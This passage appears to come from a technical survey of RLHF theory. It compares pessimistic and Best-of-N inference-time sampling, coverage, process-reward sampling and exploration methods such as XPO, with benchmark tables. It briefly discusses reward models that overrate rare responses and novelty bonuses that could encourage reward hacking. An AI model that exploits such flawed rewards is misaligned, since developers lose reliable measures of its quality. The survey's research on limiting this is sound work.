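Setting $\beta$ to $\varepsilon/\sqrt{C^{\pi^*}}$ makes all three terms about $\sqrt{C^{\pi^*}\varepsilon^2}$, which matches the general lower bound up to a constant. The required $N$ is then about $R\sqrt{C^{\pi^*}}/\varepsilon$. As the reward model improves, this $N$ grows faster than the best $N$ for Best-of-N, but Huang and colleagues prove that any algorithm needs at least about $1/\varepsilon$ draws to reach that bound.

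They call the method "scaling-monotonic" because, for a fixed $\beta$, the same guarantee holds however large $N$ becomes. The name slightly overstates the theorem, since performance that exceeds the bound at some $N$ can still fall as $N$ grows, though never below the bound. As with χPO, the best $\beta$ depends on unknown quantities, here the coverage coefficient and the reward model's error. Best-of-N, however, can fail to reach the general limit even when both are known.

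### Tests on mathematics and chemistry questions

Huang and colleagues tested the two methods on GSM8K (grade-school math), MATH (harder problems) and college mathematics and chemistry questions from MMLU. They used four reward models, ranging from OASST (1.4 billion parameters) to ARMO-RM (based on an 8-billion-parameter model). For each question they generated about 20,000 responses and repeatedly drew smaller samples from them. The table shows the percentage change in GSM8K accuracy relative to the starting model, with $N = 8{,}192$. Standard errors are between 0.8 and 2.0.

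| Starting model | OASST, pessimism | OASST, Best-of-N | ARMO-RM, pessimism | ARMO-RM, Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | +0.9 | −5.6 | +12.4 | +13.1 |
| Phi-3-Small | +0.3 | −3.1 | +4.8 | +5.9 |
| Mistral-7B | +4.2 | −12.1 | +53.2 | +63.7 |
| Llama-3-3B | +5.2 | −4.4 | +29.7 | +30.5 |

With the weak OASST reward model, Best-of-N made every starting model worse, and pessimism prevented the loss. On MATH, the same reward model lowered Mistral's accuracy by 20% under Best-of-N and raised it by 10% under pessimism. Pessimism lost this advantage with the better reward models. The two methods were within about a point of each other on GSM8K with the 3-billion-parameter LLAMA-RM, and Best-of-N was clearly better for Mistral with ARMO-RM. The MMLU results have standard errors of roughly 5 to 11 points, so they are weak evidence. A smaller test on general instructions (AlpacaEval 2.0)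 was also too noisy to show which method was better.

These comparisons use the best $\beta$ for pessimism but a fixed, very large $N$ for Best-of-N. When $N$ was also well chosen, the two methods performed similarly. The experiments show that pessimism protects against drawing too many responses, but give little evidence that it finds better answers. Huang and colleagues suspect the results were similar because answers were scored only as right or wrong, which makes the average and largest probability ratios equal. They expect a bigger difference on tasks where the reasoning is also graded, such as proofs, but did not test this.

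The ARMO-RM result has a simpler explanation. For one GSM8K question they examined closely, the highest-scoring answer was correct, so Best-of-N with enough draws would always be right. Pessimism then only makes good answers less likely to be chosen. A small enough $\beta$ would make the method nearly as greedy as Best-of-N, so the 10-point loss on Mistral presumably also reflects the values of $\beta$ they tried.

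### What an average error hides

Two reward models can both have an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01 and behave very differently. Suppose one is off by 0.01 on every response, while the other is exactly right except that it overrates one response in 10,000 by one point. Best-of-N can lose at most 0.02 through misranking with the first model. With the second, 10,000 draws have a 63% chance of including the overrated response.

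The flaw would also be hard to find, because a developer who checked the second reward model against perfect judgments of 1,000 sampled responses would miss the bad one 90% of the time and measure an error of zero. InferenceTimePessimism limits the harm without identifying the bad response. At $\beta = 0.01$, it would return that response at most about 1% of the time.

The average also counts underrating and overrating equally, even though a rare response does the most harm when the reward model overrates it. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that another measure of error might give tighter bounds.

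### Scoring partial answers

Best-of-N wastes computation on responses that go wrong early. *Reject, Resample, Repeat* (Golowich, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies methods that score responses while the model is still writing them. A process reward model estimates the average final reward the reference policy would earn if it continued from a partial response. Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) keeps $N$ partial responses, extends each by one step, and then resamples them according to how much their scores rose or fell, so it tends to copy promising responses and drop poor ones.

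The analysis covers errors in the partial scores but assumes that the score of a finished answer is exact, so it doesn't address overoptimization of a flawed final reward. SMC also has a different goal. It aims to sample from the reference policy reweighted by reward, which for right-or-wrong tasks means reproducing the reference policy's correct answers in their original proportions.

The main theorem has two conditions. At each step, the target policy may make no continuation more than $A$ times as likely as the reference policy does. The distributions implied by the estimated and true partial scores may differ by a chi-squared divergence of at most $E$. For answers of $H$ steps, the total variation distance between SMC's output and the target is then at most

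$$\sqrt{\frac{H^2 A\,(E+1)}{N}}.$$

This distance is the largest error in the probability of any set of answers. The second condition limits the average error, so the guarantee can hold even if a few partial scores are bad. But with 100 steps, $A = 2$ and $E = 1$, the bound requires 4 million partial answers to guarantee a distance of 0.1.

SMC needs at least about $\sqrt{H}$ partial answers for a response of length $H$, even when every partial score is exact. Golowich and colleagues remove this requirement for exact scores by adding rejection sampling. They also prove that when scores are off by a constant factor, any method that ignores later scores when deciding which partial answers to keep needs at least about $\log H/\log\log H$ of them. Their algorithms require more than this, and whether the gap can be closed is an open question.

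Their experiments used a small Qwen model with a 7-billion-parameter process reward model and $N = 32$. SMC was at least as accurate as Best-of-N on the vast majority of 500 MATH problems, though it calls the process reward model far more often for the same $N$. The theory did not predict which scorers would work best. On ten problems where they varied the scorer, accuracy was often higher when the measured divergence was larger. They suspect that sharper scores remove more wrong partial answers but also lose some kinds of correct answer. The output then matches the target distribution less closely, but this doesn't matter when one correct answer is enough.

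### Where coverage comes from

All of these methods depend on a reference policy that already gives good responses reasonably often. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen and colleagues ask why ordinary language-model training would produce such a policy. They draw a response from a target distribution $\pi$ and compare its probability there with its probability under the trained model $\hat\pi$. Their coverage profile is the chance that the model makes the response at least $N$ times rarer:

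$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi \,\|\, \hat\pi) = P_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\hat\pi(y \mid x)} \ge N\right],$$

where the probability also averages over prompts. Small values are good. The coverage coefficient is the average of the same ratio, so the profile is at most the coefficient divided by $N$.

With an exact reward, Best-of-N with somewhat more than $N$ draws falls short of the target by at most about this amount. Conversely, for any model and target, there is some task on which Best-of-N with $N$ draws falls short by at least half of $\mathrm{Cov}_{2N}$. In this sense, coverage is both sufficient and necessary for Best-of-N. Chen and colleagues do not prove that reinforcement learning needs coverage, and say that the minimal conditions for reinforcement learning are unclear.

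Developers usually track cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability that the model gives to real text. This can be a poor guide to coverage because a few responses can dominate an average of logarithms. Suppose a response has probability 0.001 and never appears among 1,000 training examples, which happens 37% of the time. A model that copies the observed frequencies gives it probability zero, so the cross-entropy is infinite even though the model covers 99.9% of responses.

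The main theorem shows that this is a general pattern. If the model class contains the true data distribution, the model with the highest likelihood on $n$ examples has a coverage profile bounded by two terms. Both shrink as $n$ grows, and neither depends explicitly on the length of the text, whereas cross-entropy can converge more slowly on longer texts. The first term also shrinks as $1/\log N$, because each training example to which a model assigns a probability $N$ times too low reduces its log-likelihood by $\log N$. A model with many such examples cannot have the highest likelihood. The result is weaker for training as developers do it. In a simplified linear model, a single pass of stochastic gradient descent can give coverage that worsens with length, and normalizing the gradients removes this dependence.

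Chen and colleagues tested the idea on small transformers trained to find paths through graphs. The KL divergence from the data distribution, which differs from cross-entropy only by a constant, grew in proportion to path length, while coverage stayed about the same. In another experiment, 90% of the fine-tuning examples followed one rule and 10% the opposite rule, and the input did not show which applied. KL divergence fell throughout training, but coverage improved and then got worse as the model gave too little probability to the rarer rule.

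In a simplified calculation, a model that follows the common rule 90% of the time is right on 82% of prompts with a single draw, while a model that divides its answers evenly is right on 50%. With ten draws and a perfect checker, the even model finds the right answer on 99.9% of prompts and the first model on 96.5%. The first model is therefore the worse starting point for Best-of-N here, even though it has the lower cross-entropy.

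Chen and colleagues therefore propose choosing checkpoints (saved versions of a model from different points in training) by a tournament. For each checkpoint and opponent, the developer counts the held-out examples to which the opponent gives at least $N$ times as much probability. The winner is the checkpoint whose highest count against any opponent is smallest. In the graph experiment, the tournament chose checkpoints that did better with many draws than the one with the lowest KL divergence. The theoretical guarantee is loose. With $N = 100$, one version guarantees that the winner's coverage at 1,000 draws is about as good as the best candidate's at 10, plus an error of order 0.1 and a term that shrinks with more held-out data. The experiments used small models on an artificial task, so they do not show how much a tournament would help with a large language model.

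The theory assumes that good responses already occur in the training data with reasonable probability. Arithmetic experiments by Krishnamurthy and colleagues show how much this matters. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on solutions that worked forward from the starting value, one on solutions that worked backward from the result, and one on a mixture. All three began with about 80% accuracy on problems of two to five steps. After reinforcement learning on problems of six to nine steps, the forward and backward models leveled off at about 60% and 50%, while the mixed model reached at least 95% by learning which method suited which problem. The researchers saw no new method emerge during reinforcement learning.

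## When must a model explore beyond what it already does?

If the reference policy almost never gives a good response, a fixed set of comparisons will contain little to learn from, and the developer has to collect new ones. The obvious way is to keep sampling from the model as it trains and have annotators compare the results. Xie and colleagues call this passive exploration in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, because new behavior turns up only by chance, and they argue that it can take far too long.

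### How long chance can take

Their example is online DPO, which adds a comparison between two of the current policy's responses in each round and reruns DPO. Xie and colleagues prove that for any $\beta$ below about 0.087 there is a problem with a single prompt and two possible responses on which online DPO can get stuck. With a probability that does not shrink as $\beta$ does, every policy it produces falls short of the best one by at least 1/8, in true reward minus the KL penalty, for as long as

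$$T \le \tfrac{1}{2}\, e^{1/(8\beta)}.$$

At $\beta = 0.01$ that is about 134,000 rounds.

To see where such a number comes from, suppose one response earns one point more reward than the common one, but the reference policy gives it only once in 268,000 tries. Always giving it would incur a KL penalty of just 0.125 at $\beta = 0.01$, so the best policy gives it almost every time. Online DPO makes 268,000 draws in 134,000 rounds, and there is a 37% chance that none of them is the better response. Until it appears, every round compares the common response with itself. The two terms in the DPO loss then cancel for any policy, so training leaves the policy where it started.

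The limit drops quickly as the penalty gets heavier, to 259 rounds at $\beta = 0.02$ and six at $\beta = 0.05$. It also applies to a reference policy deliberately chosen to be difficult. The result therefore shows a risk when the penalty is weak and coverage is poor, and online DPO may do well elsewhere. But a developer needs a weak penalty if the model is to do something the reference policy hardly ever does.

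### What sampling during training does achieve

Sampling from the current policy also limits drift. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, compare DPO on fixed data with PPO and other reinforcement learning methods. The reinforcement learning methods sample new responses throughout training but score them with a reward model fitted to the same fixed comparisons, so only the responses are online, not the feedback.

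They prove that DPO needs global coverage, which means there is a fixed limit on how many times more likely any policy can make a response than the reference policy does. Their counterexample has three responses, and the reference policy never gives the third. Suppose DPO's implied rewards for the first two are each too low by 0.01. At $\beta = 0.1$, this error lowers both probabilities by about 9.5%, and the missing probability goes to the third response. The DPO loss does not penalize this, because the third response never appears in the data. The KL divergence becomes infinite, because the policy now gives a response that the reference policy never gives.

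PPO would sample the third response and incur the KL penalty for it. If the reward model's scores stay between $-R'$ and $R'$, the trained policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is at most $2R'/\beta$, so the reference policy only has to cover policies within that distance. This condition is weaker but still demanding. With $R' = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the distance is 20, so the reference policy must cover even a policy that always gives a response the reference policy gives once in 485 million tries. Song and colleagues conjecture that a KL penalty is too weak to provide a single-policy guarantee, which agrees with Huang and colleagues' argument for the chi-squared penalty.

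Song and colleagues also added a KL penalty to DPO, computed on fresh, unlabeled samples. In summarization tests with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, this raised the win rate from 44.4% to 50.5% and lowered the KL divergence from 69 to 49. But the model cannot learn from unlabeled samples which responses are good, so the penalty does not help it learn to produce an excellent response that never appears.

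### Exploratory Preference Optimization

Exploratory Preference Optimization, or XPO (with a Latin X, and easily confused with χPO), makes two changes to online DPO. Each round goes as follows:

1. The current policy gives one response to a prompt and the reference policy gives the other, $\tilde y$.
2. An annotator compares them, and the pair joins the dataset.
3. The developer finds the policy that minimizes the DPO loss plus $\alpha \sum_i \log \pi(\tilde y_i \mid x_i)$, where the sum runs over the reference policy's responses so far.

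The added term pushes down the probability of what the reference policy tends to produce. It is not obvious that this amounts to optimism. By DPO's identity, a policy with implied reward $r$ satisfies

$$\beta \log \pi(\tilde y \mid x) = \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(\tilde y \mid x) + r(x, \tilde y) - \beta \log Z(x).$$

The first term on the right does not depend on the policy being trained. The last term, $\beta \log Z(x)$, is the highest penalized reward any policy could get if $r$ were the true reward. Lowering the left side therefore means preferring, among the reward functions that fit the comparisons, one under which a policy could improve a lot on the reference policy's usual responses.

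Suppose the reference policy gives response A 99% of the time and B 1% of the time, and B has not yet come up. A reward function that scores B one point above A then fits the data as well as one that scores B one point below A. At $\beta = 0.1$, the first implies a policy that gives A only 0.4% of the time, while the second implies one that gives A almost always. The added term favors the first, so the algorithm tries B. If the second is correct, annotators will prefer A 73% of the time, and after a few comparisons its better fit to the data will outweigh the added term. This works only if $\alpha$ is small. Above roughly 0.09 in this example, the added term would outweigh the evidence no matter how many comparisons were collected.

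Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, prove that a common form of the exploration bonus, which rewards only a high $\beta \log Z(x)$, has no effect under a KL penalty. This is because adding the same constant to every reward raises the bonus without changing any comparison or policy. The constant cancels in XPO's term, which Li and colleagues confirm meets their condition for optimism.

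### Why the sign can go either way

The supervised loss that Liu and colleagues added to DPO has the opposite sign from XPO's added term. It raises the probability of good responses in the data to be pessimistic, whereas XPO lowers the probability of reference responses to be optimistic. Both can be right because a mistaken bet on B can be corrected with new feedback but not with fixed data.

A developer could also explore while annotators are available, then train the final model pessimistically on all the data collected. Xie and colleagues do not test this.

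The case for optimism depends on the new feedback being right. In Xie and colleagues' experiment, a fixed preference model provided the feedback instead of annotators. If such a model overrates B, trying B produces more comparisons in B's favor, and exploration leads the policy toward the error.

### Coverability and the guarantee

Because XPO collects its own data, its guarantee does not have to depend on how well the reference policy covers good responses. It depends on coverability, which for a single prompt is

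$$C_{\text{cov}}(\Pi) = \min_{\mu}\, \max_{\pi \in \Pi,\, y}\, \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y)}.$$

Here $\mu$ can be any distribution over responses, so coverability measures how well the best possible dataset could cover every policy in the set $\Pi$. It equals the sum, over all responses, of the highest probability any policy in $\Pi$ assigns to each response. With two responses, it is at most 2, even if the reference policy produces one of them only once in 268,000 tries.

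The theorem assumes Bradley-Terry preferences with total rewards between 0 and $R$. The set $\Pi$ must contain the best policy for the KL-penalized true reward, and $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ must stay between $-V$ and $V$ for every policy in it. With a suitable $\alpha$, the best policy found in $T$ rounds then satisfies, with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

$$J_\beta(\pi^*_\beta) - J_\beta(\hat\pi) \lesssim (V + R)\, e^{2R} \sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{cov}}(\Pi)\, \log(|\Pi| T/\delta)\, \log^2 T}{T}},$$

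where $J_\beta$ is the true reward minus the KL penalty and $\pi^*_\beta$ is the policy that maximizes it. The factor of $e^{1/(8\beta)}$ that can defeat online DPO has gone.

Some searches remain hard even with XPO. If $\Pi$ contains a million policies that each always give a different response, coverability is a million, and XPO may have to try most of those responses. For language models, the general upper bound on coverability is the vocabulary size raised to the power of the response length. Xie and colleagues note that coverability can be far smaller when the policies are similar, but nobody can determine its value for a real network.

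Training may also fail to find the policy the theorem requires. The added term makes the objective non-convex even for simple log-linear policies, and Xie and colleagues expect optimization to get harder as $\beta$ approaches zero, where exploration matters most.

Like Huang and colleagues, they describe the factor $e^{2R}$ as intrinsic to the Bradley-Terry model. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that online feedback can avoid it. The problem is that once the current policy is far better than the reference policy it is compared with, it wins almost every comparison, and the results give little information about how to improve further. Their algorithm, SE-POPO, periodically replaces the opponent with a better policy and bases its bonus on the chance of winning instead of on reward. The number of comparisons it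 needs then grows as $R^7$, while the corresponding factor for XPO is $e^{4R}$. At $R = 5$, these factors are about 78,000 and nearly 500 million. The main proof assumes that preference probabilities are linear in known features. A developer with fixed data cannot choose the opponent, so this result does not help χPO.

### A case where no bonus is needed

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict this. Its algorithm draws one response from the current policy and one from the reference policy, fits the comparisons, and uses the resulting estimate unchanged, much like XPO with $\alpha = 0$. Wu, Yang and colleagues prove that the algorithm's total regret over $T$ rounds grows only as $\log T$.

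However, their bound includes a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, a KL-penalized policy can raise a response's probability by at most this factor, so the reference policy's own responses will eventually supply the necessary information. At $\beta = 1$ the factor is only 2.7 and this happens soon, but at $\beta = 0.01$ the factor is about $10^{43}$. This fits Xie and colleagues' lower bound, which is also exponential in $1/\beta$. Whether a model must explore deliberately thus depends largely on how far the penalty lets it move from the reference policy. Wu and colleagues ran their simulations at $\beta = 1$ with six possible actions, and even there the greedy method had slightly higher regret than the optimistic ones.

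### Tests of XPO

Xie et al. trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds, with a large batch of comparisons in each. The baseline was iterative DPO, the same procedure without the added term. Chen et al. and Li et al. later ran the same comparison as a baseline for their own methods. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2 are both chat benchmarks. All figures are percentages.

| Source | Test | XPO | Iterative DPO |
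|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | AlpacaEval 2 | 29.35 | 27.33 |
| Xie and colleagues | Arena-Hard | 27.2 | 24.9 |
| Xie and colleagues | GSM8K | 75.97 | 72.93 |
| Chen and colleagues | AlpacaEval 2 | 38.23 | 36.10 |
| Chen and colleagues | Held-out prompts, Llama | 73.01 | 72.37 |
| Li and colleagues | Held-out prompts, Llama | 72.40 | 73.11 |
| Li and colleagues | Held-out prompts, Mistral | 79.71 | 78.42 |

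XPO is ahead in six of the seven rows, but never by much. Xie and colleagues warn that changing the random seed can move the chat win rates by 3 to 4 points, which is more than any of the chat differences here. On MT-Bench, another chat test, Chen and colleagues found XPO slightly behind, at 8.21 against 8.28. They also found that its responses were about 4% longer, and they attribute this to the added term, since a longer response has a lower probability. XPO's gain is probably small, if there is one.

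Xie and colleagues also suggest that XPO needs less data. Their model, trained on two responses per prompt, roughly matched one trained on the best and worst of eight, which takes four times as many samples. The XPO model scored higher on Arena-Hard (27.2 to 23.1) and lower on AlpacaEval 2 and GSM8K. But plain iterative DPO, also with two responses per prompt, beat the eight-response model on Arena-Hard too, so the exploration bonus cannot explain all of XPO's advantage there.

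Ordinary chat prompts may be poorly suited to showing the effect of exploration bonuses, because the starting model already covers decent answers to them. Li and colleagues tested their own bonuses on harder material by removing every math problem that Qwen2.5-7B could solve within two attempts and training on the remaining 12,000. With 16 attempts per problem, models trained with the bonuses solved 65–66% of OlympiadBench, compared with 58% under DPO, and 28–29% of AIME 2025, compared with 23%. These gains are larger than those on chat prompts, as the theory predicts. The test did not include XPO.

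### Looking for responses that differ

Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, a paper Krishnamurthy co-wrote, measure novelty directly. They summarize each response as a vector $h$, the average of the model's last-layer hidden states, and give it the bonus

$$h^\top \Big(\lambda I + \sum_j h_j h_j^\top\Big)^{-1} h,$$

where the sum runs over earlier responses. With $\lambda = 1$ and vectors of length 1, a response that points in the same direction as nine earlier ones gets a bonus of 0.1, while one at right angles to them all gets 1.

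They first used the bonus without any training, to choose which responses from a large pool to send to a checker. For Qwen2.5-14B, this improved efficiency by more than 50% on four math and coding benchmarks, measured by the number of checks needed to find a correct answer. The gains were largest on hard questions. The weakest models gained nothing or got worse, presumably because their hidden states poorly reflect which differences between responses matter. The bonus also failed on responses sampled at high temperature, where incoherent text can look novel. The whole pool still has to be generated, so the method reduces the number of checks but not the computation spent on generating responses. This suits problems where checking takes a lot of time or money. In a preliminary test on protein design, the average number of checks fell from 240 to 6.7, although each check was a computer prediction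 of the protein's structure, not a laboratory experiment.

Tuyls and colleagues then added the bonus to GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples a group of responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Plain GRPO improved Qwen2.5-7B's results when it had a few attempts at each problem, but with many attempts the trained model did worse than the original because its answers had become less varied. The bonus prevented this decline. On AIME 2024, the model trained with the bonus solved as many problems in 80 attempts as the plain GRPO model did in 256, though the test has only 30 problems. Another method, which rewards correct but unlikely answers, did slightly better than the bonus with up to 64 attempts.

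The original model also gave lower probability to the responses of the model trained with the bonus, which Tuyls and colleagues take as a sign of new behavior. This evidence is suggestive, but an improbable solution can still use a familiar method. During training, the bonus compares a response only with others in the same group and starts over with each batch, so it encourages variety more than a systematic search.

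All of these training rewards came from a checker with access to the right answer. With a learned reward model, a novelty bonus would steer the policy toward unfamiliar responses, where the reward model is least reliable. Tuyls and colleagues leave open how to explore in that setting without encouraging reward hacking.

### Does reinforcement learning find new strategies?

In the arithmetic experiments of *Select and Improve*, the models that had learned only one strategy leveled off at 50% to 60% accuracy because each mastered the problems its strategy suited and was close to guessing on the others. The problems use arithmetic modulo 11 with the numbers relabeled at random, so a blind guess is right about 9% of the time. After reinforcement learning, the model that had learned only to work forward got 99% of problems right when it had to compute a result and 11% when it had to recover the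 starting value. The model that had learned only to work backward got 12% of the first kind right and 96% of the second. Rewarding lucky guesses doesn't teach the model the missing strategy, because the guesses contain no better method to reinforce.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues found a similar limit when they chained problems together. Reinforcement learning extended the skill to chains of three to five if fine-tuning had included chains of two, but brought no improvement if it had included none, even though the model could solve the separate parts. They note that this is in tension with other work in which models did learn to combine skills.

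No new strategy emerged in any of these experiments, but they used GRPO with an ordinary KL penalty and no exploration bonus. They therefore tested passive exploration and don't show whether deliberate exploration would have found the missing strategy. The representation bonus might not have been enough, since it can only reinforce responses that the model samples, here in groups of eight. XPO can make a response more likely before it has been sampled, but which unsampled responses become more likely depends on how the network generalizes, which the theorem does not address.
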